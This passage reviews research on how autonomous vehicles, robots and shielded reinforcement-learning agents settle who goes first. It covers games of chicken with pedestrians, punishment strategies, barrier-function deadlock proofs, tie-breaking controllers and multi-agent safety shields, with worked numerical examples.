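The simple game has only one move, whereas people approaching a crossing have several seconds to adjust. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled the approach as a series of small games of chicken. Two agents approach the same point along a row of squares. On each turn, both agents simultaneously choose whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Both want to save time, but both suffer a large loss if they reach the point together.

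The value of any position depends on the positions that can follow it. With the agents *y* and *x* squares from the crossing point, the next turn is a game with four possible results:

$$v_{y,x} = v\begin{pmatrix} v_{y-1,x-1} & v_{y-1,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,x-1} & v_{y-2,x-2} \end{pmatrix}$$

The outer *v* is what each agent can expect from that game in equilibrium. Since every move takes both agents closer, one can work backwards from the end.

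A stripped-down version with the payoffs from the narrow gap gives a feel for the solution. If exactly one driver slows down, the matter is settled, and the other goes first. If both slow down or neither does, they are one turn closer, and if the tie lasts through the final turn, they crash. Let −*L* be what each driver can expect if the current turn ends in a tie. The drivers are indifferent between slow and fast when each slows down with probability

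$$s = \frac{L}{1+2L}$$

On the final turn *L* is 100, so *s* is 100/201, or just under a half. The expected payoff from reaching that turn is −100 × 100/201, or about −50, and this value is used as −*L* on the turn before. Working backwards in this way, *s* is 42 percent with six turns left, 22 percent with eight and 0.6 percent with ten. The drivers hold their speed while they are far apart and become more likely to yield as they approach. About one encounter in 200 still ends in a crash.

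The full model behaves similarly. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, report that the probability of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half, and that the probability that someone has yielded by then never quite reaches one. Fox and colleagues concluded that if position is the only signal, optimal behaviour for both agents must include some chance of a collision. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, apply this to automated cars. A car that always yields makes no progress through a series of pedestrians who know it will yield, but occasionally refusing gives some of them a reason to wait.

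Programming a car to hit people occasionally is obviously unacceptable, as Camara and Fox say, but they observe that the equations also work with a milder penalty that occurs more often. They list horns and jets of water among the options under debate, and they explore having the car make assertive pedestrians uncomfortable by coming close to them. In the simplified model, if the penalty is 3 rather than 100, the pedestrian and the car both incur it in about one encounter in seven. Soni and Fox fitted the model to people crossing in front of a real but very slow vehicle, and in the best fit a "crash" was only as bad as losing 3 seconds. They suggest that the pedestrians were avoiding an invasion of their personal space as well as a collision, although nobody in that experiment could have been run over.

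Even the milder penalty is possible only if the safety envelope lets the car come uncomfortably close to pedestrians. A wide margin around them would rule out both this penalty and the collision.

The model can show how much a car gains by sometimes refusing to slow down, but it has no action for stopping completely, because a game in which both sides can stop might never end. A car with a strict envelope does stop completely, and the model cannot represent two agents that have both stopped and have to get moving again.

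Camara and Fox report that when a crash harms one side more, that weaker side yields more often. They suggest that this makes it rational to buy a heavy car, and that taxes could discourage the resulting arms race. Their result is plausible, but it does not follow from the game of chicken alone. In the simple mixed equilibrium, each side goes with the probability that makes the other indifferent between going and yielding. If a pedestrian would lose 1,000 in a crash and a driver would lose 10, the pedestrian goes with probability 1/11 and the driver with probability 1/1,001, so the weaker side goes more often. Camara and Fox's opposite result probably depends on how one of several equilibria is selected in the sequential model, for which Fox and colleagues proposed a new method.

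### How much the other side has to know and trust

The prediction of constant exploitation depends on people recognising an automated car and knowing that it always yields. Suppose that human drivers fail to yield in one encounter out of 20, that automated cars always yield, and that nobody can tell them apart. With the payoffs above, pushing in becomes worthwhile only when more than about 80 percent of the cars are automated. Below that share, the risk of meeting a human driver who won't yield deters people from pushing in. A car that conspicuous roof sensors identify as automated loses this protection, even when few other cars are automated.

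Pedestrians also have to be almost certain that the car will stop before it makes sense to step out in front of it. Soni and Fox suggest that people in real traffic would consider a collision as bad as a delay of something like millions of seconds. If being hit is as bad as losing one million seconds and stepping out saves 10, stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below about 1 in 100,000. A proof might justify this much confidence in the car's planning, but it does not cover a failed sensor or worn brakes. Most pedestrians will never read the proof and will judge by what they have seen such cars do.

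Whether a car's guarantee to brake changes a pedestrian's best choice depends on the car's speed and distance. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a pedestrian deciding whether to cross, without a zebra crossing, in front of an approaching vehicle of unknown type. The payoffs are differences in time, and the pedestrian needs about 2.67 seconds to cross. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 37 metres in that time, so beyond 37 metres the pedestrian can cross whether or not it brakes. If the car responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it covers only about 28 metres in the same time. The guarantee therefore changes the pedestrian's best choice only when the car is between 28 and 37 metres away. Any closer, and the car would hit the pedestrian despite the guarantee. At 20 kilometres an hour the range is roughly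 7 to 15 metres, and the pedestrian can step out when the car is little more than a second away. A guarantee to brake therefore gives pedestrians the most power on slow city streets.

### Repetition, law and courtesy

Players who meet repeatedly can also sustain cooperation by threatening to punish those who break it, a well-known result in game theory called the folk theorem. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses this result to design a formal response to exploitation. The setting is a one-lane bridge where the car that starts closer has the right of way. A cautious automated car backs off whenever a human driver takes the bridge out of turn. The paper's alternative is a car that follows the right-of-way rules until the human bullies it, then punishes the human in the next round.

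The punishment has to lower the human's payoff without lowering the car's more than necessary. Cooper and colleagues set a limit on the human's payoff, then compute the best behaviour for the car that keeps even a human who plays optimally within that limit. With this behaviour, the car drives onto the bridge first and blocks it for 18 seconds before moving on, without causing or threatening a collision.

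Their figures let us estimate when this works. In the simplified game used for the computation, the human earns about 12 cents if the car yields, about 10 if the car goes first, and at most 2 under punishment. Bullying therefore gains about 2 cents now and costs at least 8 in the next round, so it pays only if the chance of meeting the car again is below one in four. Two strangers at a merge will rarely meet again, but the cars in a fleet could share records of past encounters, and even without them they share a reputation. Schelling notes that a union with many negotiations ahead can convincingly refuse a concession, because it would have to make the same concession everywhere. A fleet operator is in a similar position, except that a strict envelope already requires every one of its cars to yield.

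The punishing car must also be able to take the bridge first, even when the human starts closer. An envelope that made it wait for the human to yield would prevent both bullying and punishment. On a real road, an 18-second blockade would also delay everyone queuing behind the offender.

Legal penalties can change the payoffs without the car having to punish anyone. If going first is worth 1 and the penalty for taking someone's priority is 50, a driver is better off waiting if the chance of getting caught exceeds 2 percent. An automated car's cameras could raise that chance considerably if the police acted on the recordings. Enforcement helps where the car has priority, but not when its lane ends and it has to merge, because drivers who refuse to let it in are usually within their rights.

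There the car depends on courtesy. Someone who cares about a stranger's time a quarter as much as their own will give way once the stranger stands to gain more than four times what they would lose. A car that has visibly been stuck for a minute may meet this condition, although an empty one might get less sympathy. Few people need to be this generous. If one driver in 20 makes room, the car waits for about 20 drivers on average, or 40 seconds at two seconds per driver. People do exploit yielding cars in some experiments, including the one by Cooper and colleagues, but Camara and Fox's prediction of zero progress holds only if *all* pedestrians take advantage of the car.

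### How an envelope can commit a car

The envelope can give an agent bargaining power as well as take it away, because in some states stopping is no longer safe.

Suppose two cars approach the narrow gap from opposite sides at 10 metres per second. The automated car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 13.3 metres to stop. The human driver responds in one second and brakes at 4 m/s², so they need 22.5 metres. Once the automated car is less than 13.3 metres from the gap, it can no longer stop in time to give way, even if its planner is designed to yield. The only action its filter can still prove safe may be to drive through. Schelling describes the advantage of negotiating through an agent whose instructions are visible and impossible to change, and a safety filter comes close to being such an agent.

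But the filter lets the car reach that point only if the human driver is still at least 22.5 metres from the gap and can stop, and only if the behavioural assumptions allow the car to rely on the driver stopping. The automated car therefore needs a lead of about 9 metres, or 0.9 seconds. If the two cars are level, the human passes the point of no return first. The automated car then has to stop because it still can, so its quick reactions and good brakes weaken its bargaining position.

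Speed has the opposite effect. At 15 metres per second the automated car needs 26 metres to stop, so it becomes committed earlier, and a lead of half a second is enough. A planner that learns by trial and error might therefore start rushing towards gaps while staying within its envelope. Whether this is reasonable bargaining or bad driving depends on the speed limit and on how the human driver feels about having to brake. The commitment is useless if the human doesn't notice it or wrongly believes that an automated car can always stop.

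### Signals that a yielding driver would not send

A signal is usually convincing only if a driver who is about to yield would not want to send it. Suppose that going first adds 1 to either kind of driver's utility. A signal then separates drivers who will go from those who are bluffing if sending it reduces utility by less than 1 for the first kind and by more than 1 for the second. Accelerating towards the gap can meet this condition, because a driver who goes loses almost nothing by it, while a bluffer has to brake hard at the last moment and risks a crash. Using an indicator has almost no downside for either kind, so it cannot show determination. But a driver who is willing to yield can still learn from it what the other driver wants, and that is often enough for them to give way.

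An envelope mainly removes the costly signals a car could use to claim priority. The car may not accelerate past the point where it can still stop unless the other driver has room to brake, and it may not start crossing the lane marking in front of a driver who is too close. Within those limits, its acceleration is less convincing than a human driver's because others know that it can and will stop. In the merge example, the car can still use its indicator, its horn, and the small sideways shift that RSS allows.

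The car can still show convincingly that it will wait by slowing down early. A driver who intended to go first would lose time by doing this, so other people can believe the signal. But the car has few convincing ways to show that it will go.

Verified software could make up for some of this. Schelling remarks that a penalty for lying can help an honest negotiator, because it makes evidence such as a tax return more believable. By the same reasoning, a lamp that provably lights up only when the car can no longer stop would be credible even though switching it on involves no sacrifice. Fox and colleagues likewise suggest additional forms of signalling to reduce the collisions in their model. At the narrow gap, though, the lamp would light up only when the car already had its lead of 0.9 seconds, because in every other case the envelope would have made it brake.

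## Proofs that safe robots can block each other

If both cars at the narrow gap are automated and arrive at the same time, each car's safety envelope makes it brake, and each then waits for the other. Game theory predicts this standoff from the payoffs. Multi-robot researchers have derived it from the equations of motion of robots that use control barrier functions as safety filters. Their proofs also show where the robots stop and what would get them moving again.

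### The condition that a barrier function enforces

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, study robots that move on a flat floor and can set their velocity directly. For two robots at positions $p_1$ and $p_2$ that must stay at least $D_s$ apart, the barrier function is

$$h = \|p_1 - p_2\|^2 - D_s^2$$

The filter keeps this number from going negative by enforcing

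$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant that the designer picks. At the margin $h$ is zero, so it may not fall at all.

Each robot takes on half of this duty. Robot 1 has a simple planner that asks for a velocity $\hat u_1$ pointing straight at the goal, with a speed proportional to the remaining distance. The filter then finds the closest permitted velocity by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear constraints:

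$$\min_{u_1}\ \|u_1-\hat u_1\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad -(p_1-p_2)^{\top}u_1 \le \frac{\gamma}{4}\,h$$

If the robots are a distance $D$ apart, the constraint limits robot 1's speed straight towards robot 2 to $\gamma h/4D$. It does not restrict motion sideways or away. Robot 2 solves the same problem with the roles swapped.

### Two robots meet head-on

Suppose the margin is 1 metre, $\gamma$ is 1 per second and the robots start 5 metres apart, facing each other. Each robot's goal is 1 metre behind the other's starting point. The planners command a speed of half the remaining distance per second, which is 3 metres per second at the start. The filters allow each robot 1.2 metres per second when they are 5 metres apart, 0.38 at 2 metres, 0.05 at 1.1 metres and zero at 1 metre. After five seconds the robots are 1.08 metres apart and barely moving. Each is still about 4 metres from its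 goal, and its planner is commanding 2 metres per second.

A step to the side would be safe and would let the robots pass. The filter never selects it, because the filter only minimises the distance to the planner's command. If the command is 2 metres per second straight ahead, standing still differs from the command by 2 metres per second. Sidestepping at 0.5 metres per second differs by $\sqrt{4.25}$, or about 2.06, so the filter keeps the robot still.

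Grover and colleagues proved that two robots deadlock whenever they and their goals lie on one line and each goal is beyond the other robot's starting point. Making one planner more assertive changes the timing but doesn't prevent the deadlock. If one planner commands a higher speed, that robot's constraint takes effect earlier, while the other robot continues freely for a while. Then the second constraint takes effect too, and both robots stop at the margin.

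Two robots also block each other at a doorway when they approach it from the left and the right at the same angle. Once they reach the margin, the filters remove the part of each velocity that points towards the other robot and leave the forward part. The robots advance side by side until the door frame blocks both, and the barrier functions for the walls then remove the forward part as well.

One robot could still get through if the other backed away. The original condition on $dh/dt$ would allow this, since $h$ does not fall if one robot advances exactly as fast as the other retreats. Splitting the condition equally between the robots rules this out, because at the margin neither robot may approach the other, even if the other is backing away.

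### The deadlock theorems

Grover and colleagues define a robot as deadlocked when its filter returns zero velocity although its planner asks for movement. From the conditions that any solution of the quadratic program must satisfy, they derive that a deadlocked robot $i$ obeys

$$\hat u_i = \tfrac12\sum_j \mu_{ij}\,(p_j-p_i)$$

The sum runs over the robots exactly at the margin, and each $\mu_{ij} \ge 0$ measures how strongly that robot's constraint binds. The equation has the form of a balance of forces, as if a spring pulled the robot towards its goal and its neighbours' pushes cancelled the pull.

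They also proved two properties of deadlock for a pair of robots. First, the robots in deadlock are exactly $D_s$ apart, so the deadlock states lie on the boundary of the safe set, where $h$ is zero. Second, deadlock states exist for every margin $D_s$ and every planner gain. In one such state, the robots are on the line between their goals, $D_s$ apart, and each blocks the other's way. In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (2019), Grover, Liu and Sycara had already reached similar results for robots that control their acceleration within limits.

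The number of ways to get stuck grows quickly as robots are added. Grover and colleagues counted 4 possible arrangements of touching margins for three robots and 18 for four. Their formula gives a minimum of almost two million for ten robots, if swapping two robots counts as a new arrangement.

These results explain why a safety proof does not establish liveness. The proof shows that $h$ never becomes negative, which is also true if the robots stand still forever. The quadratic program must satisfy safety as a constraint, but reaching the goal appears only in the objective it minimizes, which may stay high indefinitely.

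However, the theorems apply to a filter combined with a particular planner. In open space, the planner causes the deadlock, because the envelope permits a sidestep and a robot whose planner proposed one would get through. At the doorway, one robot has to wait, and a better planner helps only if both robots' planners agree on which one. More permissive filters would not produce that agreement.

### How much exact symmetry matters

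A head-on deadlock needs perfect alignment. Grover and colleagues proved that the deadlock states of two robots have measure zero, so a pair placed at random has no chance of being in one. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) cites a recent analysis that found two-robot deadlock to be an unstable saddle point, which means that the slightest sideways disturbance ends it. In the example above, robots at the margin that are misaligned by a tenth of a degree slide around each other and are side by side after about two seconds.

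Laboratory results are consistent with this. Grover and colleagues tested their work on Khepera robots, which are small and wheeled, and found that two robots deadlocked only if they were perfectly aligned at the start. Sensor noise made this alignment so hard to arrange that the researchers had to start the robots in a deadlock to test their remedy.

Three Khepera robots, however, did deadlock when they set out from the corners of a triangle towards the opposite sides, and somebody had to intervene by hand. The geometry may explain why. A robot with one neighbour at its margin stops only if its goal is directly behind that neighbour, but a robot with two such neighbours stops if its goal lies in any direction between them. In an equilateral triangle that range is 60 degrees, which is too wide for a little noise to free the robot.

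Deadlock states can therefore be very rare among all possible states and still be where the robots end up, much as a marble in a bowl settles at the lowest point. Walls restrict movement in the same way as extra neighbours, so doorways and corridors should be more prone to deadlock than open floors. Newer barrier functions have not removed the problem. *FORMULA* (2026), which uses a neural network to learn barrier functions, reports that without its separate deadlock resolver, four simulated robots can stall in front of an intersection.

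Grover and colleagues object to freeing deadlocked robots with a small random push, because the same filter then takes over again and nothing stops the robots from falling back into deadlock. In their method, the robots detect the deadlock, rotate around each other at exactly the safe distance until they have swapped places, and then drive to their goals. They prove that two robots using this method will reach their goals, and they extend the method to three. The robots have to carry out the same manoeuvre, and they need enough free floor space to rotate.

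### Breaking the tie with a change of speed

When two people meet at a doorway, one slows down a little and the other goes first, so they don't circle each other. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) presents a controller that imitates this. It defines a social mini-game as an encounter in which the robots' preferred paths would make them occupy the same space for some time, with no conflict-free alternative among those paths. Most of its examples are at doorways, hallways and intersections.

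Their controller detects a coming deadlock from the angle between the line joining the two robots and their relative velocity. If the angle is zero and the robots are getting closer, each sees the other at a constant bearing, which is a sign of a collision course. The angle grows as one robot becomes faster than the other.

Suppose both robots have length $l$ and are a distance $d$ from the point where their paths cross. The leader must travel $d + l$ to clear that point before the follower has travelled $d$, so it must move $1 + l/d$ times as fast as the follower. For robots half a metre long, the factor is 1.25 at a distance of 2 metres and 2 at half a metre. Chandra and colleagues use a factor of two throughout, which corresponds to an angle of about 0.3 radians, or 18 degrees.

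When the angle falls below this threshold, the controller changes the robots' speeds to the nearest pair with a ratio of two. If they are travelling at 1.0 and 0.9 metres per second, the faster one speeds up to 1.16 and the slower one slows to 0.58, while both stay on their paths. For robots that control their acceleration, an additional barrier function enforces the ratio, so the same optimisation ensures both safety and liveness.

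In simulations with two robots, three methods without a tie-breaker deadlocked in every trial, at the doorway, the intersection and the hallway alike. One of them combined barrier functions with a planner that looks ahead, so planning ahead is not enough by itself. The doorway results show what the different ways of breaking the tie cost:

| Method at the doorway | Deadlocks | Collisions | Deviation from path | Last robot's time relative to the first's |
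|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead planner with barrier functions | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| Random pushes | 0% | 0% | 1.87 m | 2.68 |
| Auction for who goes first | 0% | 0% | 0.15 m | 3.37 |
| Learned collision avoidance (CADRL) | 0% | 50% | 1.00 m | 3.50 |
| Change of speed | 0% | 0% | 0.09 m | 1.005 |

The tests on real machines were small. Chandra and colleagues sent model racing cars, a wheeled Jackal robot and a four-legged Spot through a gap about half a metre wide. In one series, two model cars tried five combinations of speeds. They succeeded in the three where one car was at least twice as fast as the other and failed in the other two. The robots passed through at a rate of 2.0 per second per metre of door width, close to the 2.0 to 2.1 reported for people. The comparison is weak because two robots reach that rate at a half-metre door if they get through in two seconds, while a crowd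 has to sustain that rate.

### Two successors from 2025

The speed rule requires each robot to know the others' positions and speeds. In *LIVEPOINT*, Chen and Chandra (2025) combined it with barrier functions computed directly from point clouds, the sets of distance measurements that lidars and depth cameras produce. They simulated two drones 50 times at a doorway 0.3 metres wide and 50 times at an intersection, and every run succeeded. At the doorway, the second drone took 11.7 seconds, 28 percent longer than the first drone's 9.1. At the intersection, the difference was 50 percent. These are probably more realistic estimates of how much yielding slows a robot than the half a percent in the earlier simulation.

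When Chen and Chandra switched off the tie-breaker, the drones crashed in all 100 runs instead of deadlocking, although the barrier function was still active. This is probably because the barrier function treats every point in the cloud as stationary, so its guarantee does not cover other moving drones. The look-ahead planner with barrier functions also behaved differently here, crashing in every doorway run and deadlocking in every intersection run. An unresolved tie can evidently end in either a deadlock or a collision, depending on details of the machine and the model.

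Every method in these tests either succeeded in all 50 runs of a scenario or failed in all 50. The runs must have been very similar, so they provide much less evidence than 50 different encounters would.

*Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) changes the robots' paths instead of their speeds. Each robot computes a risk score from how close the others are and how fast it is approaching them. When the score is low, the robot heads straight for its goal. As the score rises, the controller gradually rotates the direction it treats as leading to the goal, so that the pull toward the goal no longer lines up with the push away from a neighbour.

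Zhang and colleagues proved that robots with this controller avoid deadlock from any starting state in which the pull and the push are not aligned. If the two align exactly while the resolver is active, the optimisation may have no solution. The robot then stops while the controller turns the goal direction at a small fixed rate.

In Zhang and colleagues' main simulation, four robots swap places across an open area. With ordinary barrier functions, the robots stall near the middle after about 70 time steps. An earlier resolver gets them through but makes them detour from the beginning, and the new one gets them to their goals sooner. The team also simulated up to 12 robots and had four real ones swap places around a fifth parked in the middle, with a motion-capture system broadcasting every robot's position. None of these tests included a doorway, which may leave no room for a detour.

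### Is breaking a tie a negotiation?

The speed rule fits the definition of implicit bargaining, since the robots settle who goes first through movement alone. But they have little to bargain about, because the robot that happens to be slightly faster goes first, even if the other is in more of a hurry. The rule works like the convention of keeping to the right, which helps everyone as long as everyone follows it. Chandra and colleagues call their robots non-cooperative because each one minimises its own costs, but all of them still obey the speed rule.

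If the speeds are equal, the rule does not determine which robot goes first. Two identical robots that run the same program in mirror-image positions will keep making mirror-image moves unless something breaks the symmetry. For this case, Chandra and colleagues add an auction in which each robot bids according to how much it values going first. The auction is closer to a negotiation than the speed rule because it takes the robots' interests into account. But it requires a central program to collect the bids and announce the order, and a robot cannot count on having one when it meets an unfamiliar robot.

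A person may not follow the rule, so Chandra and colleagues have the robot make the whole change of speed, on the assumption that the person keeps walking as before. If the person walks at 1.0 metres per second and the robot moves at 0.9, the robot slows to 0.5, half the person's speed. If the robot moves at 1.0 and the person walks at 0.9, the robot should speed up to 1.8, twice the person's speed. The Jackal's top speed is 1.5 metres per second, so it could not reach 1.8 and would have to start its manoeuvre further from the door.

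Chandra and colleagues demonstrated both responses with a human participant. The robot slowed down and followed the person through a doorway, and at an intersection it sped up when the person hesitated. This shows that the method can work with a person, but not how often it does. The assumption that people keep their speed is also doubtful, because polite people slow down too. If the robot and the person both drop to 0.5 metres per second, they are tied again and have no auction to break the tie.

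A selfish agent can exploit the rule by approaching the door fast. The slower robot responds by slowing down further, so the selfish agent always goes first. If two robots both use this tactic, their safety filters stop them at the margin, and they deadlock as before.

The theorems apply only when both sides have filters that stop them. A human driver next to the merging car has no such filter and drives past, so only the automated car is stuck. Two automated cars in a narrow street are more like the robots at the doorway, although cars cannot change velocity instantly or slide sideways as the robots in the simplest proofs can.

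Robots do not need to negotiate when one operator controls all of them. Rostomyan and colleagues designed a central controller for warehouse robots whose corridors cross. The operator fills in a "yielding matrix" that specifies which robot in each pair should tend to give way. The controller then makes that robot accelerate less, even before any safety constraint takes effect. These preferences do not fix the order of crossing in advance. They also derived conditions on the matrix and the planner under which the robots cannot deadlock, however many there are. The matrix does not help when a robot meets someone at a doorway whom the operator does not control, such as an employee of another company or a member of the public.

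## Simulations of learning agents under safety constraints

The robots in the deadlock proofs have fixed planners that repeatedly choose the same blocked move. A planner that learns by trial and error might find a way around the block, or it might learn not to try. To find out which, researchers train simulated agents with and without a safety filter, or shield, and compare their rewards.

### How a shield acts on a learner

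*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes two main ways to attach a shield. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. A post-shield, like the merging car's filter, replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Designers often combine a post-shield with a penalty for every replaced action, so the agent gradually stops proposing unsafe ones.

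Probabilistic shields make risky actions less likely without always ruling them out. If the agent would choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the shield changes this to

$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{safe} \mid s)}\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $P(\text{safe} \mid s)$ is the average safety of the agent's original choices. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go or wait, going is safe with probability 0.2, and waiting is always safe. The average safety is 0.6, so the shield lowers the probability of going from 50 to 17 percent. A shield like this makes the agent safer on average, but it guarantees nothing about a single step unless it gives the unsafe actions a safety of exactly zero.

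### One central shield

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first shields with a guarantee for several learning agents. Its central shield checks the actions that all agents propose and replaces any unsafe combination, changing as few agents' actions as possible. In the paper's example, a blue agent stays where it is and an orange agent tries to move into the same square. The shield makes the orange agent stay too and penalizes it by one point. If both agents had tried to move into the same empty square, changing either action would have been enough, so the rule of changing as few actions as possible doesn't determine which agent has to wait.

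ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shielded agents on four grid maps where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. The shielded agents never collided. On three of the maps they also earned more reward than unshielded agents that used the same learning method, probably because they wasted less of their training on crashes. On the fourth map, called Pentagon, they needed 12.1 steps, about 10 percent more than the 11.0 the unshielded agents needed.

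The same paper shows that agents can also become timid without a shield. When the researchers replaced the shield with a higher penalty for collisions, one type of learner stopped trying to reach its target on two of the maps, and it still had no guarantee against collisions.

A central shield becomes exponentially harder to compute as agents are added, and the researchers could not build one for more than two agents on these maps. They therefore also tried several smaller shields, each responsible for a block of nine squares, and agents had to ask permission to cross from one block to the next. These shields also prevented all collisions, but the Pentagon journey took 13.2 steps. In another task, where four agents swapped sides, unshielded agents earned more than shielded ones but had 14,419 collisions in 20,000 training episodes.

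### Why separate shields have to forbid more

Both designs need instant communication between the agents and the shields. Strangers at a merge don't have that, so each needs its own shield. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a very small example of what agents lose with separate shields. Two agents can each go or wait, and the only unsafe combination is both going. A central shield can allow the other three combinations.

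Separate shields can let the first agent go while the second waits, or the reverse, but they cannot leave both options open at the same moment. Leaving both open would require each shield to let its agent go, and because the agents choose independently, they might then both go, which would be unsafe. If each shield has to be safe whatever the other agent does, both agents must wait.

This is the narrow gap from the game of chicken, and the separate shields remove exactly what the two drivers would negotiate about. Some room for bargaining remains earlier in the approach, because the actions a shield allows can depend on the agents' positions.

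*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) showed how to split a central shield into separate ones. The algorithm starts from one safe combination of actions, then adds actions for one agent at a time and keeps each addition only if every resulting combination is safe. Where the agents compete for space, one gets the right of way. At the narrow gap, the first agent could go or wait and the second would have to wait.

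With five actions per agent, there are 25 possible combinations, of which the central shield allowed 23.30 on average and the separate shields 22.07. The separate shields therefore forbade about 70 percent more combinations (2.93 against 1.70). The difference in allowed combinations looks small because most of these states involve no conflict. The separate shields are stricter mainly when the agents are close together, which is when they need to settle who goes first.

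Melcer and colleagues concluded that separate shields and a central shield performed comparably. In six of the eight grid tests, agents with separate shields earned less, and in two of these the gap was more than twice its standard error (80 points against 88 on the Pentagon map and 73 against 78 on another, both with random starting positions). In a different task, where the agents had momentum and could not see each other's speed, agents with separate shields earned more, about 81 to 83 points against 71. To explain results like this, Melcer and colleagues later suggested that a central shield makes learning harder because it may allow an action at one moment and forbid it at the next for reasons the agent cannot observe.

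### When the agents cannot see each other

The cost can be much larger if the agents have different information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, tested this with a task called Flashlight. Two agents move around a dark grid, see only the neighbouring squares, and must move at every step. Each has a flashlight that reveals the other agent within five squares for one step and then has to recharge. These are the average scores on a 6×6 grid:

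| Recharge time | Separate shields | Separate shields that remember one step | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 4 steps | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| 5 steps | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 |

The unshielded agents had between five and seven safety violations per 100 episodes, and the shielded agents had none. With a long recharge time, however, separate shields left the agents barely able to do the task. Most of this loss in performance came from missing information, since the central shield enforced the same rule with little loss. Remembering a single step recovered much of the performance, because an agent that has just seen the other knows for a short while where the other cannot be.

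The agents in Flashlight can at least look without getting closer to each other, but a merging car often has to move to find out what another driver will do.

### Promises made in advance

Agents can regain some of the actions they lose to safety constraints by agreeing beforehand on who will do what. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) proposes doing this by arranging the agents in an order, so that each agent's shield can rely on what the agents before it have guaranteed.

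Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises, in which each agent relies on all the others, and check the whole set at once. If the second agent promises always to wait, the first agent's shield can safely let it go. In one of their benchmarks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. A shield that has to allow for a holder stepping off must keep the runner out of the doorways, but once the holders have promised to stay, it can let the runner through.

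In three of the six benchmarks, no workable set of ordinary separate shields existed for the chosen safety rule. Where such shields did exist, agents with certified promises scored higher and nearly matched centrally controlled agents. Each setting had only three training runs, but the main finding follows from the logic of the small example, so it doesn't depend much on the statistics.

The promises work because the agents share a goal. During training, a selection procedure tests different sets of promises and favours those that raise the team's total reward, so it doesn't matter which agent has to wait. Two drivers at a merge, however, would each prefer the other to make the promise, and nobody has trained them together.

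### Shields that produced cooperation

*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) reports large gains from giving probabilistic shields to agents playing games that game theorists use to study cooperation. The shields discussed so far left agents worse off or made little difference.

In Stag Hunt, two players choose at the same time between hunting a stag and catching a hare. If both hunt the stag, each earns 5. A player who hunts it alone receives a penalty, while catching a hare brings a small but certain gain. Unshielded agents settled on the hare and earned 1.99 per step, while shielded agents always hunted the stag and earned 5.00.

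With these payoffs, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than 60 percent of the time. Unshielded agents that start out choosing at random hunt the stag about half the time, so each learns that hunting the hare has the higher payoff. As each agent hunts the hare more often, the stag becomes an even worse choice for the other.

Chatterji and Acar also built a version on a 5×5 grid with one stag and two plants. Catching the stag together earns each agent 10 points, trying alone loses 2, and gathering a plant earns 2. A weak shield took effect only near the stag and made an agent move in when both agents were beside it. A strong shield made the agents walk to the stag from anywhere, wait beside it for the partner, and then hunt. The counts below cover both agents, and the reward is the average per agent over an episode of 200 steps.

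| Shield | Plants | Stag catches | Failed solo hunts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| Weak | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 68.5 |
| Strong | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 386.9 |

The strictest shield gave the best result by a wide margin. Both shields also led to more failed solo hunts than no shield, which is unexpected for a safety constraint. The agents took more risks because the shields made cooperation more likely to succeed.

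Centipede is a game in which a pot of money grows as long as both players continue. Either can stop at any time and take slightly more than half. Shielded agents played to the end and earned 100.5 each, while unshielded ones averaged about 42 with one learning method and 35 with another. Agents that explore at random rarely discover the larger payoffs from continuing. If each continues with probability one half, both continue only a quarter of the time, and they reach the fifth of 50 stages in one game out of 256.

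In the public goods game, players put coins into a common pot, which is multiplied and split equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. The multiplier changes from round to round. Unshielded pairs kept their coins in rounds when it was below 1 and contributed when it was above 2. The shield instead estimated the multiplier's long-run average and pushed the agents to contribute if that was above 1. This made cooperation steadier, especially for averages between 1 and 2. When the average was 0.5, shielded agents correctly learned to keep their coins, but they earned slightly less than unshielded ones because they missed the occasional profitable round.

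### What did these shields forbid?

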